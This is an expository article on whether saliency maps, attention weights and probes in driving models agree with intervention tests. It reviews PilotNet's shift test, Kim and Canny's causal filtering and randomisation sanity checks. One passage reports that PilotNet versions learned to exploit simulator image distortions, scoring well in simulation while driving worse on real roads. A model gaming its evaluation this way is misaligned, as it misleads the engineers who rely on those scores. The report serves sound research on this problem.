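# Whether saliency maps and probes agree with intervention results in driving models

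## What saliency maps, probes and interventions each measure

A driving model is a trained network that takes in camera images, or a list of the objects around a car, and returns a steering angle, a speed or a planned path. Training adjusts the network's many weights until its output resembles what a human driver or an expert program did in the same scenes. Inspecting these weights does not reveal whether the car slows for a pedestrian, for the crossing she is standing on, or for the brake lights of the car in front.

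Researchers study how a driving model produces its output in two ways. One is to take measurements from the network as it runs. A saliency map scores each pixel or region by how much it matters to the output. Attention weights are the proportions in which many networks mix information from one part of the input into another. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regressor trained on the network's internal activations to test whether they contain a given quantity. The other way is to intervene by changing one part of the input or internal state, holding the rest fixed, and measuring the output again.

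People describe the results of saliency maps, probes and interventions in the same words, saying that the model "depends on" the car ahead or "looks at" the pedestrian. These phrases can refer to several different quantities, and for one object in one scene, one quantity can be large while another is zero.

A driving model can be written as a function f(x), where x is the input. For a camera model, x is a long list of pixel values. For an object-level planner, it is a list of entries, each with a position, a heading and a class such as "vehicle". The output may also have several parts. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) describes the planner PlanT 2.0, which returns eight waypoints spaced evenly in time and twenty path points a metre apart. Two of the waypoints set the car's speed, and the path points set its steering. An object can affect the speed but not the steering,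 so anyone who says the model depends on an object has to specify which output they mean.

Now take an invented driving model, far simpler than any real one. A first stage turns the camera image into a single number p, the evidence for a pedestrian in the road, between 0 and 1. A second stage turns p into a planned speed:

speed = 8 · max(0, 1 − 2p) m/s

With no pedestrian, the car plans a speed of 8 m/s. The planned speed falls as the evidence for a pedestrian, p, grows. It reaches zero at p = 0.5 and stays there, so the car stands still when a pedestrian is in plain view (p = 1).

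### Gradient saliency

The oldest of the common saliency maps comes from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image x₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function:

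f(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w = ∂f/∂x at x = x₀

One backward pass through the network yields w, the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel value. The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its derivative or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among the colour channels. Simonyan and his co-authors differentiated a class score. Differentiating the steering angle or planned speed instead gives a saliency map for a driving model. One way to score a whole object is to average the map over a box around it, as Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) do for objects in video games in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*.

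The derivative measures sensitivity to a tiny change. In the invented model, the slope of the planned speed is −16 m/s per unit of p when p is below 0.5, and zero above it. When the pedestrian is in plain view, p is 1, so the gradient is zero, and the planned speed stays at 0 even if p drops to 0.6. Because the speed depends on the image only through p, the chain rule gives every pixel a derivative of zero, and the saliency map is blank. Yet removing the pedestrian raises the planned speed from 0 to 8 m/s.

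*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though the output there differs from the output at x = 0. According to the paper, this violates a basic requirement that when an input and a reference input differ in one feature and their outputs differ too, that feature should get a nonzero score.

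Gradients can also mislead where nothing has saturated. The slope is −16 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.4, but removing the faint pedestrian raises the planned speed by 1.6 m/s in the first case (from 6.4 m/s) and by 6.4 m/s in the second (from 1.6 m/s). Multiplying the slope by p captures this difference, giving −1.6 and −6.4, but at p = 1 the product is still zero because the slope is zero.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with saturation as well. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for absence, moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance covered:

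IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Going from p = 0 to p = 1, the gradient is −16 for the first half and zero for the second, so the pedestrian's attribution is −8, the whole change in speed. But the result now depends on the baseline. If the user chooses a grey image for which the first stage returns p = 0.5, the whole path lies in the flat region and the pedestrian's attribution is zero again. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and that a heat map published without stating them is incomplete.

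### Attention weights

Many recent planners are transformers. In a transformer each element of the input, an object or a patch of image, has its own vector, and each layer updates those vectors by mixing them. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the rule:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ) V

To update element i, the layer takes the dot product of element i's query vector (a row of Q) with the key vector of every element j (a row of K) and divides each result by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each of these vectors. The softmax turns the results into positive attention weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The output for element i is the sum of the value vectors vⱼ (the rows of V), each multiplied by its attention weight.

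So the attention weight describes how information is routed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez use an object's "contribution" in attention to mean how strongly the network mixes information from it into the output's representation, and they distinguish this from the object's causal impact. The weight also leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the weight and f(x) is the transformed vector, not a driving model's output.

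The invented model shows how much the omission can matter. We can add a billboard at the roadside and have the second stage use attention, with a share of 0.2 for the pedestrian and 0.8 for the billboard. The pedestrian's value is 10p and the billboard's is 0, so the mixture is 0.2 · 10p + 0.8 · 0 = 2p. The planned speed is still 8 · max(0, 1 − 2p), so the car drives exactly as before in this scene. An attention map would show the billboard four times as brightly as the pedestrian, although the billboard's value contributes nothing to the planned speed.

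PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads each (parallel sets of weights), so every pair of elements has 64 weights, and producing one score per object requires choosing how to merge them. By the later layers, the vectors already mix information from several elements, so a high weight on the billboard's vector may be a weight on information that came from the pedestrian two layers earlier.

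### Linear probes

Suppose the billboard is either red or blue, and its vector inside the network includes a number c that is 1 for red and 0 for blue. A probe can test whether the vector includes c.

Alain and Bengio introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, states the general form. Run the trained network f on a set of inputs and record its activations at some layer l, written f_l(x). Then train a second, separate model to predict a property z from those activations, on data that carry labels for z. When that second model is linear, it computes

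ẑ = wᵀf_l(x) + b

with a threshold if z is a yes-or-no property. In driving, z might be the distance to the car ahead or the presence of a cyclist. The result is the probe's accuracy or error on scenes it has not seen.

On the invented model, a probe that puts weight 1 on c and 0 on everything else recovers the billboard's colour with 100% accuracy. But the step that computes the billboard's value multiplies c by zero, and the model doesn't use c anywhere else, so repainting the billboard leaves the planned speed unchanged at every level of p. Belinkov attributes the problem to training the probe on the network's activations after the network's own training is over, when the task for which the network learned them is no longer involved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "leftover" for information that is present in a representation but that no later computation accesses.

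A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. One option is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, since even random layers preserve much of the information in the image. Another is a control task, in which the experimenter shuffles the labels so that the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the shuffled ones is called selectivity. If a probe scored 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, its accuracy would reflect its own ability to memorise more than what the network represents. These controls help establish that the information is present in the network, but even a selectivity of 100 points would not show that the network uses it.

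A probe's failure is also ambiguous. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information being present and being linearly decodable, and a linear probe tests only whether it is linearly decodable. Suppose a network encodes a red light by giving two activations the same sign, and a green light by giving them opposite signs. The two activations fully determine the light's color, and later layers can use that information, but a linear probe on those activations may do no better than guessing.

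### Interventions and the removal effect

The most direct reading of "the model depends on this object" is that the output would be different if the object were absent. The removal effect of an object o puts a number on it:

E(o) = D(f(x), f(x without o))

D is whatever distance suits the output. For speed, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez take the absolute difference Δv. For paths they take the average displacement error (ADE), which is the mean straight-line distance between corresponding points of the two paths. Metres per second and metres do not compare directly, so they divide each by its noise floor, the change in output that occurs when nothing relevant has been altered, and keep the larger ratio:

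R(o) = max(Δv/Δv_noise, ADE/ADE_noise)

In PlanT 2.0 the noise comes from the order of the object list, because the same objects in a different order give a slightly different plan. The floors are the 99th percentiles of those differences, 2.0 m/s for speed and 1.5 m for the path, and an object counts as relevant when R(o) is above 1. R(o) uses the larger ratio because an object may affect mainly the speed or mainly the path. On a road with one lane per direction, a slow car ahead may reduce the planned speed without changing the path. With a free lane alongside, the same car may change the path to an overtaking manoeuvre and barely affect the speed. If the invented model had the same speed floor, the pedestrian in plain view would score 8/2 = 4, and the faint one at p = 0.1, whose removal adds 1.6 m/s, would score 0.8 and not count as relevant.

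*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies this reasoning with Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that one. The paper also shows that the user must choose how to remove the feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to combine the measurements into a score. An object can be removed from a list by deleting its entry, but removing it from a camera image leaves a hole that must be filled, perhaps with flat grey, a blur, or a plausible piece of road.

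Atrey and colleagues classify these interventions by their effect on the scene. A distortion changes pixels without changing the state of the scene. Other interventions change the state itself, for instance by moving an object, and the image changes as a result. A "fat-hand" intervention also changes the state, but unintentionally alters other relevant things along with its target. By this classification, covering a pedestrian with a grey rectangle is a distortion. The training data may never have included a road with a grey rectangle on it, and the change in speed reflects both the loss of the pedestrian and the addition of the rectangle.

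Saliency maps and interventions are not sharply distinct. Covert and colleagues describe gradients as infinitesimal perturbations, so gradient saliency is a very small intervention on pixels. Some saliency methods make larger interventions by blurring or masking the image patch by patch and recording how the output changes. Removing an object differs in that the change is large and a car could really encounter the altered scene.

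An intervention also has to match the claim being tested. The probe's result was about the billboard's colour, so the matching test is to repaint the billboard, or to overwrite c inside the network and run the remaining layers. Neither changes the speed. Deleting the whole billboard instead tests whether its presence matters. Attention shares add up to 1, so the deletion raises the pedestrian's share from 0.2 to 1. At p = 1 the car was already stopped, but at p = 0.4 the mixture rises from 0.8 to 4 and the planned speed drops from 1.6 m/s to zero. Whether the model uses the billboard therefore depends on whether the question is about its presence, which affects the driving, or its colour, which does not.

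Removal effects need not sum to the total change in output, either. Sarpong and Commey work through the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), which could represent a car that brakes only when there is a vehicle ahead and the road is wet. Removing either condition takes the output from 1 to 0, so the two removal effects sum to 2, although removing both conditions changes the output by only 1. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) give each condition half the credit. With the baseline (1, 0), a vehicle ahead on a dry road, they give all the credit to the wet surface. Removal effects can also sum to less than the total change. If either of two objects would be enough to stop the car, removing one of them changes nothing, and both gradients are zero too, as in the two-input example in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017).

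### Scoring agreement

A gradient comes in metres per second per unit of brightness, an attention weight is a share, and a removal effect is a speed or a distance. Comparing the raw numbers makes no sense. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, faced the same difficulty between explanation methods, and most of their six measures use only the order of the features. Top-k overlap, which they call feature agreement, is the fraction of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations share:

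overlap = |top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k

Rank agreement is stricter and counts a feature only if it also holds the same position in both lists. Two further measures require the signs to match, so they can't be applied to gradient saliency in its usual form, which takes the absolute value and discards the sign. The remaining two are rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) computes both over all features, not just the top k. For n objects without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an object's two ranks. It runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order.

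When the reference is a removal effect with a threshold, the map can also be scored by precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of the objects flagged by the map whose removal effect is above the threshold. Recall is the fraction of the objects with a removal effect above the threshold that the map flags.

One saliency map can look better than another on one of these measures and worse on a different one. Here is an invented scene with five objects and two saliency maps, A and B.

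| Object | Removal effect on speed (m/s) | Rank in map A | Rank in map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 3.0 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyclist | 0.6 | 5 | 2 |
| Parked van | 0.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Billboard | 0.0 | 3 | 5 |

With a threshold of 2 m/s on the removal effect, two objects are relevant, the car ahead and the pedestrian. Map A ranks these two highest, so its overlap, precision and recall are all 1. Map B ranks the car and the cyclist highest and the pedestrian fourth, so all three measures are 0.5. Map B still has the higher Spearman correlation with the removal effect, 0.7 against 0.6 for map A. Map A's correlation is lower only because it puts the cyclist, the van and the billboard in the wrong order. The effects of these three objects all lie below the threshold, and their order by removal effect may be noise.

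Precision and recall also have a weakness, because someone must decide how many objects the map flags. Flagging all five objects in map B raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 2/5. Recall is undefined in a scene with no relevant object, and Lusvarghi and Gozalvez exclude such scenes when they compute it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of these scores use the model's own behaviour as the reference. Another way to judge a saliency map is to ask people whether it makes sense. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation of a driving model is faithful to the extent that it matches what actually changes the steering, speed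 or path.

Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse in driving, because nearly everyone has a view on what a driver should look at. A saliency map that highlights a pedestrian will satisfy most viewers. If the network actually stopped for the painted line in front of her, the map is plausible but unfaithful, and an engineer who trusts it will not anticipate that the network may fail to stop for a pedestrian where there is no line. A map that highlights a billboard looks wrong, but it may accurately show that a bad network relies on the billboard. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, and they exclude human-provided labels for the same reason. In driving, that would rule out scoring a map against the objects that annotators marked as important.

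We can test a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter to the model. The simplest test is erasure, which removes the highest-scoring regions to see whether the output changes (deletion and insertion curves do this step by step), or removes the lowest-scoring regions to see whether it stays the same. Other tests check whether the map changes when the network itself does, for example when its weights are randomised. None of these tests shows the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all measures of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The effect of removing a region is also a proxy, though it has a clear physical meaning.

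Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against classifying explanation methods as simply faithful or unfaithful. Because an explanation simplifies the model, they argue, a counterexample can always be found. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and on which inputs. In the invented car, for example, slope times evidence exactly equals the effect of removing the pedestrian when p is below 0.5, but at p = 1 it is zero, while the actual effect is 8 m/s.

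## Two early tests on steering networks: shifted pixels and masked attention

In 2017 two groups checked a heat map of a steering network against an intervention and got results that look opposite. Researchers at NVIDIA moved the highlighted parts of the image sideways and found that the steering followed. Jinkyu Kim and John Canny, at Berkeley, blacked out the highlighted parts one by one and found that more than half of them made no difference. The networks were similar, and Kim and Canny took the design of their convolutional layers from NVIDIA. Both networks turn a front-camera image into an inverse turning radius, 1/r, which is zero on a straight course and grows as the curve tightens.

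### How PilotNet's mask works

NVIDIA trained its network, PilotNet, on road images, each paired with how the human driver was steering at that moment. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes the network's nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The fully connected layers combine the last set of feature maps into one steering value.

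The saliency map, which the group calls a visualisation mask, comes from the activations of the convolutional layers:

1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one grid.
2. Enlarge the fifth layer's grid to the size of the fourth layer's. The enlargement spreads each value over the area it came from, using the layer's own filter size and stride but with every weight set to 1 and every bias to 0.
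3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the third layer's grid, and continue down to the input image.
5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

Shallow layers produce sharp maps but respond to almost any edge. Deep layers have lost much of the irrelevant detail, though their maps are coarse. Multiplying their activations keeps the sharp edges that the deep layers also respond to. If a lane line and a shadow both have an activation of 0.9 in a shallow layer, and activations of 0.8 and 0 in a deep layer, the products are 0.72 and 0, so the shadow disappears from the mask.

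The theory is in an earlier paper from the same group. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, avoid gradients on the grounds that a pixel can have a large gradient and still contribute little. They define the contribution of a pixel X by following every path P from that pixel up through the convolutional layers, multiplying along each path and adding up the paths:

φ(X) = γ(X) · Σ_P Π_{e∈P} wₑ · aₑ/(aₑ + bₑ)

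Here γ(X) is the pixel's value, wₑ is the weight of a connection e on the path, and aₑ and bₑ are the activation and bias of the neuron it leads to. What the mask computes is simpler:

φ_VBP(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ_P Π_{e∈P} aₑ

where c is a constant. The connection weights have dropped out, and they now affect the mask only through the activations they produce. Bojarski and colleagues argue that with small filters the two quantities stay close.

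Both formulas measure contribution to the last convolutional layer, but three more layers lie between it and the steering. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) objects that, since the method ignores the fully connected layers, it is hard to claim that the mask marks what contributes to the output. If those layers discard the response to an object, as the invented model discards the billboard's colour, the object is still bright in the mask.

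For the same reason, the mask can't distinguish between outputs. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a later PilotNet that returns seven trajectories at once, including one for staying in the lane and one for taking an exit. Each trajectory has its own fully connected layers on top of shared convolutional layers. The monitor in the test car still displayed a saliency map made from the shared layers, so the map was necessarily the same for staying in the lane and taking an exit.

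The evidence for the mask in 2016 was mostly visual. The group trained two steering networks on 190,000 images from a public Udacity data set and compared the masks with those of layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards over the inputs, layer by layer. The two kinds of mask looked very similar, and the new one took 2.0 milliseconds to compute, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation. The group acknowledged in a footnote that no standard measure of a visualisation's quality existed. The PilotNet masks of 2017 also look sensible. They cover lane lines, the bottoms of parked cars and the grass at the road's edge, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. That makes them plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The 2016 masks' similarity to those of another saliency method adds little evidence, because both methods could be wrong in the same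 way. An intervention was needed to find out whether the steering depended on the highlighted regions.

### The shift test

Bojarski and colleagues split each image into salient objects and background. The salient objects were the regions where the mask exceeded a threshold, expanded by 30 pixels, and the background was everything else. They then made three kinds of altered image by shifting only the salient objects, only the background, or the whole image sideways. They fed these to PilotNet and plotted the median change in 1/r over 200 images against the size of the shift.

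Shifting the salient objects changed the steering linearly with the size of the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The researchers concluded that their method finds the regions that matter most for steering.

The background condition controls for the seams left by cutting out a region and sliding it, because sliding the background leaves seams along the same outlines. If PilotNet had only been reacting to the seams, both curves should have risen.

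The experiment has no control for area. The 30 pixels of padding are there because cells in deeper layers depend on larger parts of the image. PilotNet's first three convolutional layers have 5×5 filters that move two pixels at a time, and its last two have 3×3 filters that move one. A cell in the fifth layer therefore depends on a square 61 pixels wide, or 30 pixels on each side of its centre, which fits the padding the group found by trial. But *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* gives the input size of early versions as only 209 by 65 pixels. If the padding was applied at that size and in every direction, one bright pixel in the middle of the image would become a patch covering 27% of it, and two well-separated lane lines would take up more than half its width.

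The paper doesn't report how much of the image the salient objects covered. If they covered most of it, moving them would change the steering a lot even if the mask had chosen its pixels badly. Moving random regions of the same size and shape would test for this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. A stricter comparison would move everything below the horizon, because that region contains nearly all of the lane lines and road edges and anyone can draw it without a saliency map. The group also didn't check whether a PilotNet with random weights would produce a similar mask.

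Shifting pixels sideways also makes a strong result more likely. NVIDIA's training data included images in which every pixel had moved left or right by the same amount, to imitate a car pointing slightly away from the direction of the road. Each was labelled with the steering that would correct the error, so PilotNet had learned to respond to a shifted image with a steering correction. Lane lines provide most of that cue, so moving them alone should produce most of the correction. The test is good evidence that PilotNet gets its position on the road from somewhere inside the salient regions, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of dependence, such as whether PilotNet would steer differently if a parked car were gone.

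The test moved all the salient objects together. Bojarski and colleagues also claim that PilotNet has learned to use subtle features such as bushes along the road and unusual vehicles, but their only evidence for this is the masks, because they never moved a bush by itself. Similarly, the median could stay high even if the mask had missed the important region in several dozen of the 200 images.

NVIDIA later found that versions of PilotNet had come to depend on distortions in its simulator's images, a dependence that a map of this kind is poorly suited to reveal. The simulator replays recorded video and warps each frame to show what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. The warp assumes flat ground, so anything that stands up from the road, like a utility pole, comes out distorted. In mid-2019, new versions of PilotNet kept improving in the simulator while driving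 less steadily on real roads. The clue was that networks trained only to stay in their lane performed perfect lane changes in the simulator when the human driver in the recording had changed lanes. They were steering to minimise the distortions, which led them back to the recorded path.

To measure this, the group drove the same New Jersey parkway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and replayed both recordings. A network that relies on the road should drive in the same place both times, while one that relies on the distortions should drift towards wherever the human drove. The score is roughly the share of the human's offset that the network reproduces, so if the human drove one metre off centre and the network half a metre to the same side, the score is 50%. Networks trained on human trajectories often scored above 50%, and those trained on the centre line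 of the lane scored below 5%. A saliency map could look much the same for both kinds of network, because it shows locations, and the distortions occur on the same poles, cars and road edges as the legitimate cues.

### Masking attention one blob at a time

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built their heat map into the network. Five convolutional layers reduce an image of 80 by 160 pixels to a grid of 10 by 20 cells, each with a vector xᵢ of 64 numbers. An attention layer scores every cell, using the cell's vector and the previous state h of an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from frame to frame. A softmax turns the 200 scores into weights:

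αᵢ = exp(f(xᵢ, h)) / Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ, h))

The network multiplies each vector by its weight and uses all 200 products to predict 1/r. It keeps the products separate instead of adding them together as a transformer would, which preserves the information about where each cell lies. Attention reduced accuracy little, if at all. On test drives from video released by the company Comma.ai, the best attention model's steering angle was off by 2.44° on average, compared with 2.54° for a PilotNet-style network without attention.

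Since a large attention weight doesn't guarantee that the later layers use a cell, Kim and Canny treated the attention map as a list of candidates, and tested them in a step they call causal filtering:

1. Enlarge the attention map eightfold to the size of the image and blur it.
2. Scatter 500 random points over the image, more densely where attention is higher, and do this for a run of consecutive frames.
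3. Group the points with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points lying close together and discards isolated ones. Each cluster is an attention "blob".
4. Draw the convex hull of each blob, the tightest outline around its points with no dents, and set every pixel inside it to zero.
5. Run the network on the altered image, and delete the blob from the map if masking it has no effect.

In the raw attention maps, 62% of the blobs were spurious on the Comma.ai data and 58% were spurious on a smaller set of highway drives from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley (HCE).

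Kim and Canny don't regard this as a malfunction, because attention has to pick out every place that might matter before the rest of the network can determine whether it does. They point out that road signs often stand where trees and bushes grow, so the network must attend to the bushes to rule them out as signs. They compare this to noticing something out of the corner of the eye and then looking straight at it. On this account, a bright patch on a bush is evidence that the network processed the bush, but the network then treats the bush as irrelevant.

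The percentages are less reliable than the explanation because Kim and Canny never state how small an effect had to be to count as none. Blacking out part of an image almost always changes the output slightly, so they must have used a cut-off, and a higher one would have classed more blobs as spurious. They report no noise floor on which to base the cut-off.

It is also unclear what they measured. The summary of the method refers to an effect on the network's output, but the detailed description refers to a decrease in prediction performance, meaning a larger error relative to the human driver. Masking a blob can change the output without changing the error. For example, if the human drove straight ahead and masking a blob moved the network's steering from 2° left to 2° right, the steering would change by 4° but the error would stay the same. Average test errors were between about 1.2° and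 2.6° on these two data sets, so such cases are possible, and a blob that influenced the steering could have been classed as spurious. The introduction also describes the masking as setting attention weights to zero, whereas the method section describes setting pixels to zero. They probably masked pixels, since the published version discusses feature-level masking as an alternative.

A black polygon, like a grey rectangle over a pedestrian, could change the steering just because it looks unusual. That would tend to make irrelevant blobs look causal, so it can't easily explain why so many had no effect. Redundancy is a more serious worry because it can make causal blobs look spurious. If either lane line is enough to keep the car in its lane, masking one at a time has no effect, and both count as spurious. One of the networks in *VisualBackProp* may show this kind of substitution. When the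 left marking disappears between two consecutive frames, the saliency mask shifts to the right one.

Causal filtering also tests only the regions that the attention map highlights. Regions outside the map can still contribute because softmax weights are never exactly zero, although Kim and Canny reason that these regions had no effect because attention had masked them out. Since they didn't mask any low-attention regions, they could estimate the map's precision but not its recall.

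The finding nevertheless became the standard caution about attention maps in driving. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), a later paper by Kim, Canny and three co-authors, reports that filtering reduced the number of brightly highlighted pixels by about 60%, and warns that unfiltered regions may have no causal effect. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) repeats that more than half of the highlighted areas were spurious, and notes that researchers commonly judge attention modules by looking at examples.

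### Narrowing the attention instead of filtering it

Filtering requires an extra run of the network for every blob. Kim next tried to train a network whose attention would be selective from the start. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020), a Waymo study, used ChauffeurNet, a planner that receives a top-down drawing of the scene instead of a camera image. The drawing has separate layers for the road map, the traffic lights and the other road users, and the planner outputs the car's future positions. Ordinary attention again highlighted everything that might matter, and it also made the planned path less accurate.

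Their remedy was to squeeze the attended features through a single vector:

z = Σᵢ g([aᵢ; vᵢ])

where aᵢ is the attention-weighted vector of cell i, vᵢ encodes the cell's position, and g is a small network. Since z has little room, the model does better by attending to a few important cells. Lane geometry is too detailed to fit, so it reaches the planner through a separate branch with no attention. The maps became much sparser by their entropy, −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ, which is low when a few cells hold most of the weight. The planned path was slightly more accurate than the original ChauffeurNet's.

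A design problem in ChauffeurNet supports Kim and Canny's account of spurious attention. The model can also learn to predict how other road users will move, which helps it plan. But that task requires attention to every vehicle, including those that don't affect the car's own path. Kim and Bansal had to give the prediction task its own attention branch to keep the main map readable.

A sparse map isn't necessarily faithful, and the evidence that this one is comes from a handful of edited scenes. When the researchers deleted the vehicles ahead, attention moved to a stop sign. When they changed a red light to green, attention moved from the light to the vehicles ahead. They took this as a sign that the model focuses on the correct cues. But they reported only how the map changed, and they would need to show that the planned path changed too to establish that the deleted vehicles had been influencing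 the driving. Because the attention weights must add up to 1, attention that leaves a deleted vehicle has to go somewhere else in any case.

In other scenes the attention map stayed dark where a careful driver would look, such as on the oncoming lanes at an intersection. Kim and Bansal suggest that either the planner ignored those lanes or it used them and the map failed to show it. The second explanation is possible in this design because lane geometry can reach the planner without passing through attention. Information about oncoming vehicles can reach it only through attention. Adding an oncoming vehicle to the drawing and measuring the change in the planned path would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

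### Why one test found agreement and the other did not

The results from PilotNet and from Kim and Canny's network conflict less than they seem to. A saliency map might highlight ten regions, four of which determine the steering and six of which do nothing. Moving all ten together would change the steering as much as moving the whole image, and moving the background would change nothing, so the map would pass NVIDIA's test perfectly. Masking the regions one at a time would show that six have no effect, which is about the proportion that Kim and Canny found.

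The shift test mainly checks for omissions. If the background contained something important, moving it would change the steering, so the nearly flat background curve suggests that PilotNet's mask had high recall. The test provides little evidence about precision, and the mask's generous padding makes high recall easier to achieve. Causal filtering checks precision and barely tests recall. A map that highlights too much will do well on recall and badly on precision, and Kim and Canny describe attention as intended to highlight too much.

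Some of the disagreement may still come from the maps themselves, since PilotNet's mask and a trained attention layer are different kinds of map. But the tests also differed. Moving a lane line gives a steering network a stronger and more familiar signal than blacking it out. The PilotNet test measured the median change in steering, while Kim and Canny measured loss of accuracy with an unstated cut-off. Moving PilotNet's salient objects one at a time, and masking all of Kim and Canny's blobs at once, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the maps and how much from the tests.

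## Tests of saliency maps with random weights and edited game scenes

NVIDIA's shift test and Kim and Canny's causal filtering alter the image and leave the network unchanged. Another test keeps the same image but replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. If a saliency map shows what the trained network relies on, this replacement should change the map.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests for image classifiers on this idea. They warn that some saliency maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Because objects have edges, an edge detector also tends to mark whatever a viewer expects to matter.

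### Random weights and random labels

The first test randomises the weights in a cascade. The experimenter reinitialises the output layer, recomputes the saliency map and compares it with the original, then repeats the comparison after reinitialising each further layer down to the input. For Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the cascade took 17 steps. In a variant, Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

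The second test randomises the training labels. A new network trains on shuffled labels until it reproduces more than 95% of them. It can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than chance on new images. If its saliency maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't explain what the network with true labels learned about how images relate to labels.

Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation over pixels, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness and contrast patterns in small windows, and a correlation between histograms of edge directions. As a baseline for unrelated maps, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise, and every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

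Gradient saliency maps changed substantially in both tests. So did maps from Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score and adds up the results. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network had random weights, and so did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together. In one example, a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray gave virtually indistinguishable guided backpropagation maps with trained weights and with entirely random ones.

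Integrated gradients fell in between. When the top layers were randomised, the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost at once, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks had been randomised. These maps multiply something like a gradient by the input, so the input's shapes show through even when the gradient is random. The sign matters more for driving than for most classifiers, because in a steering network it shows whether a pixel pushes the steering left or right.

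Adebayo and colleagues plotted their correlations as curves. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, reports numerical results for a cascading weight-randomization test, averaged over 40 images of apple leaves. It compares Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
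| and block 18 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and blocks 14–17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| and blocks 10–13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| and blocks 6–9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| and blocks 0–5 (whole network) | 0.18 | 0.26 |

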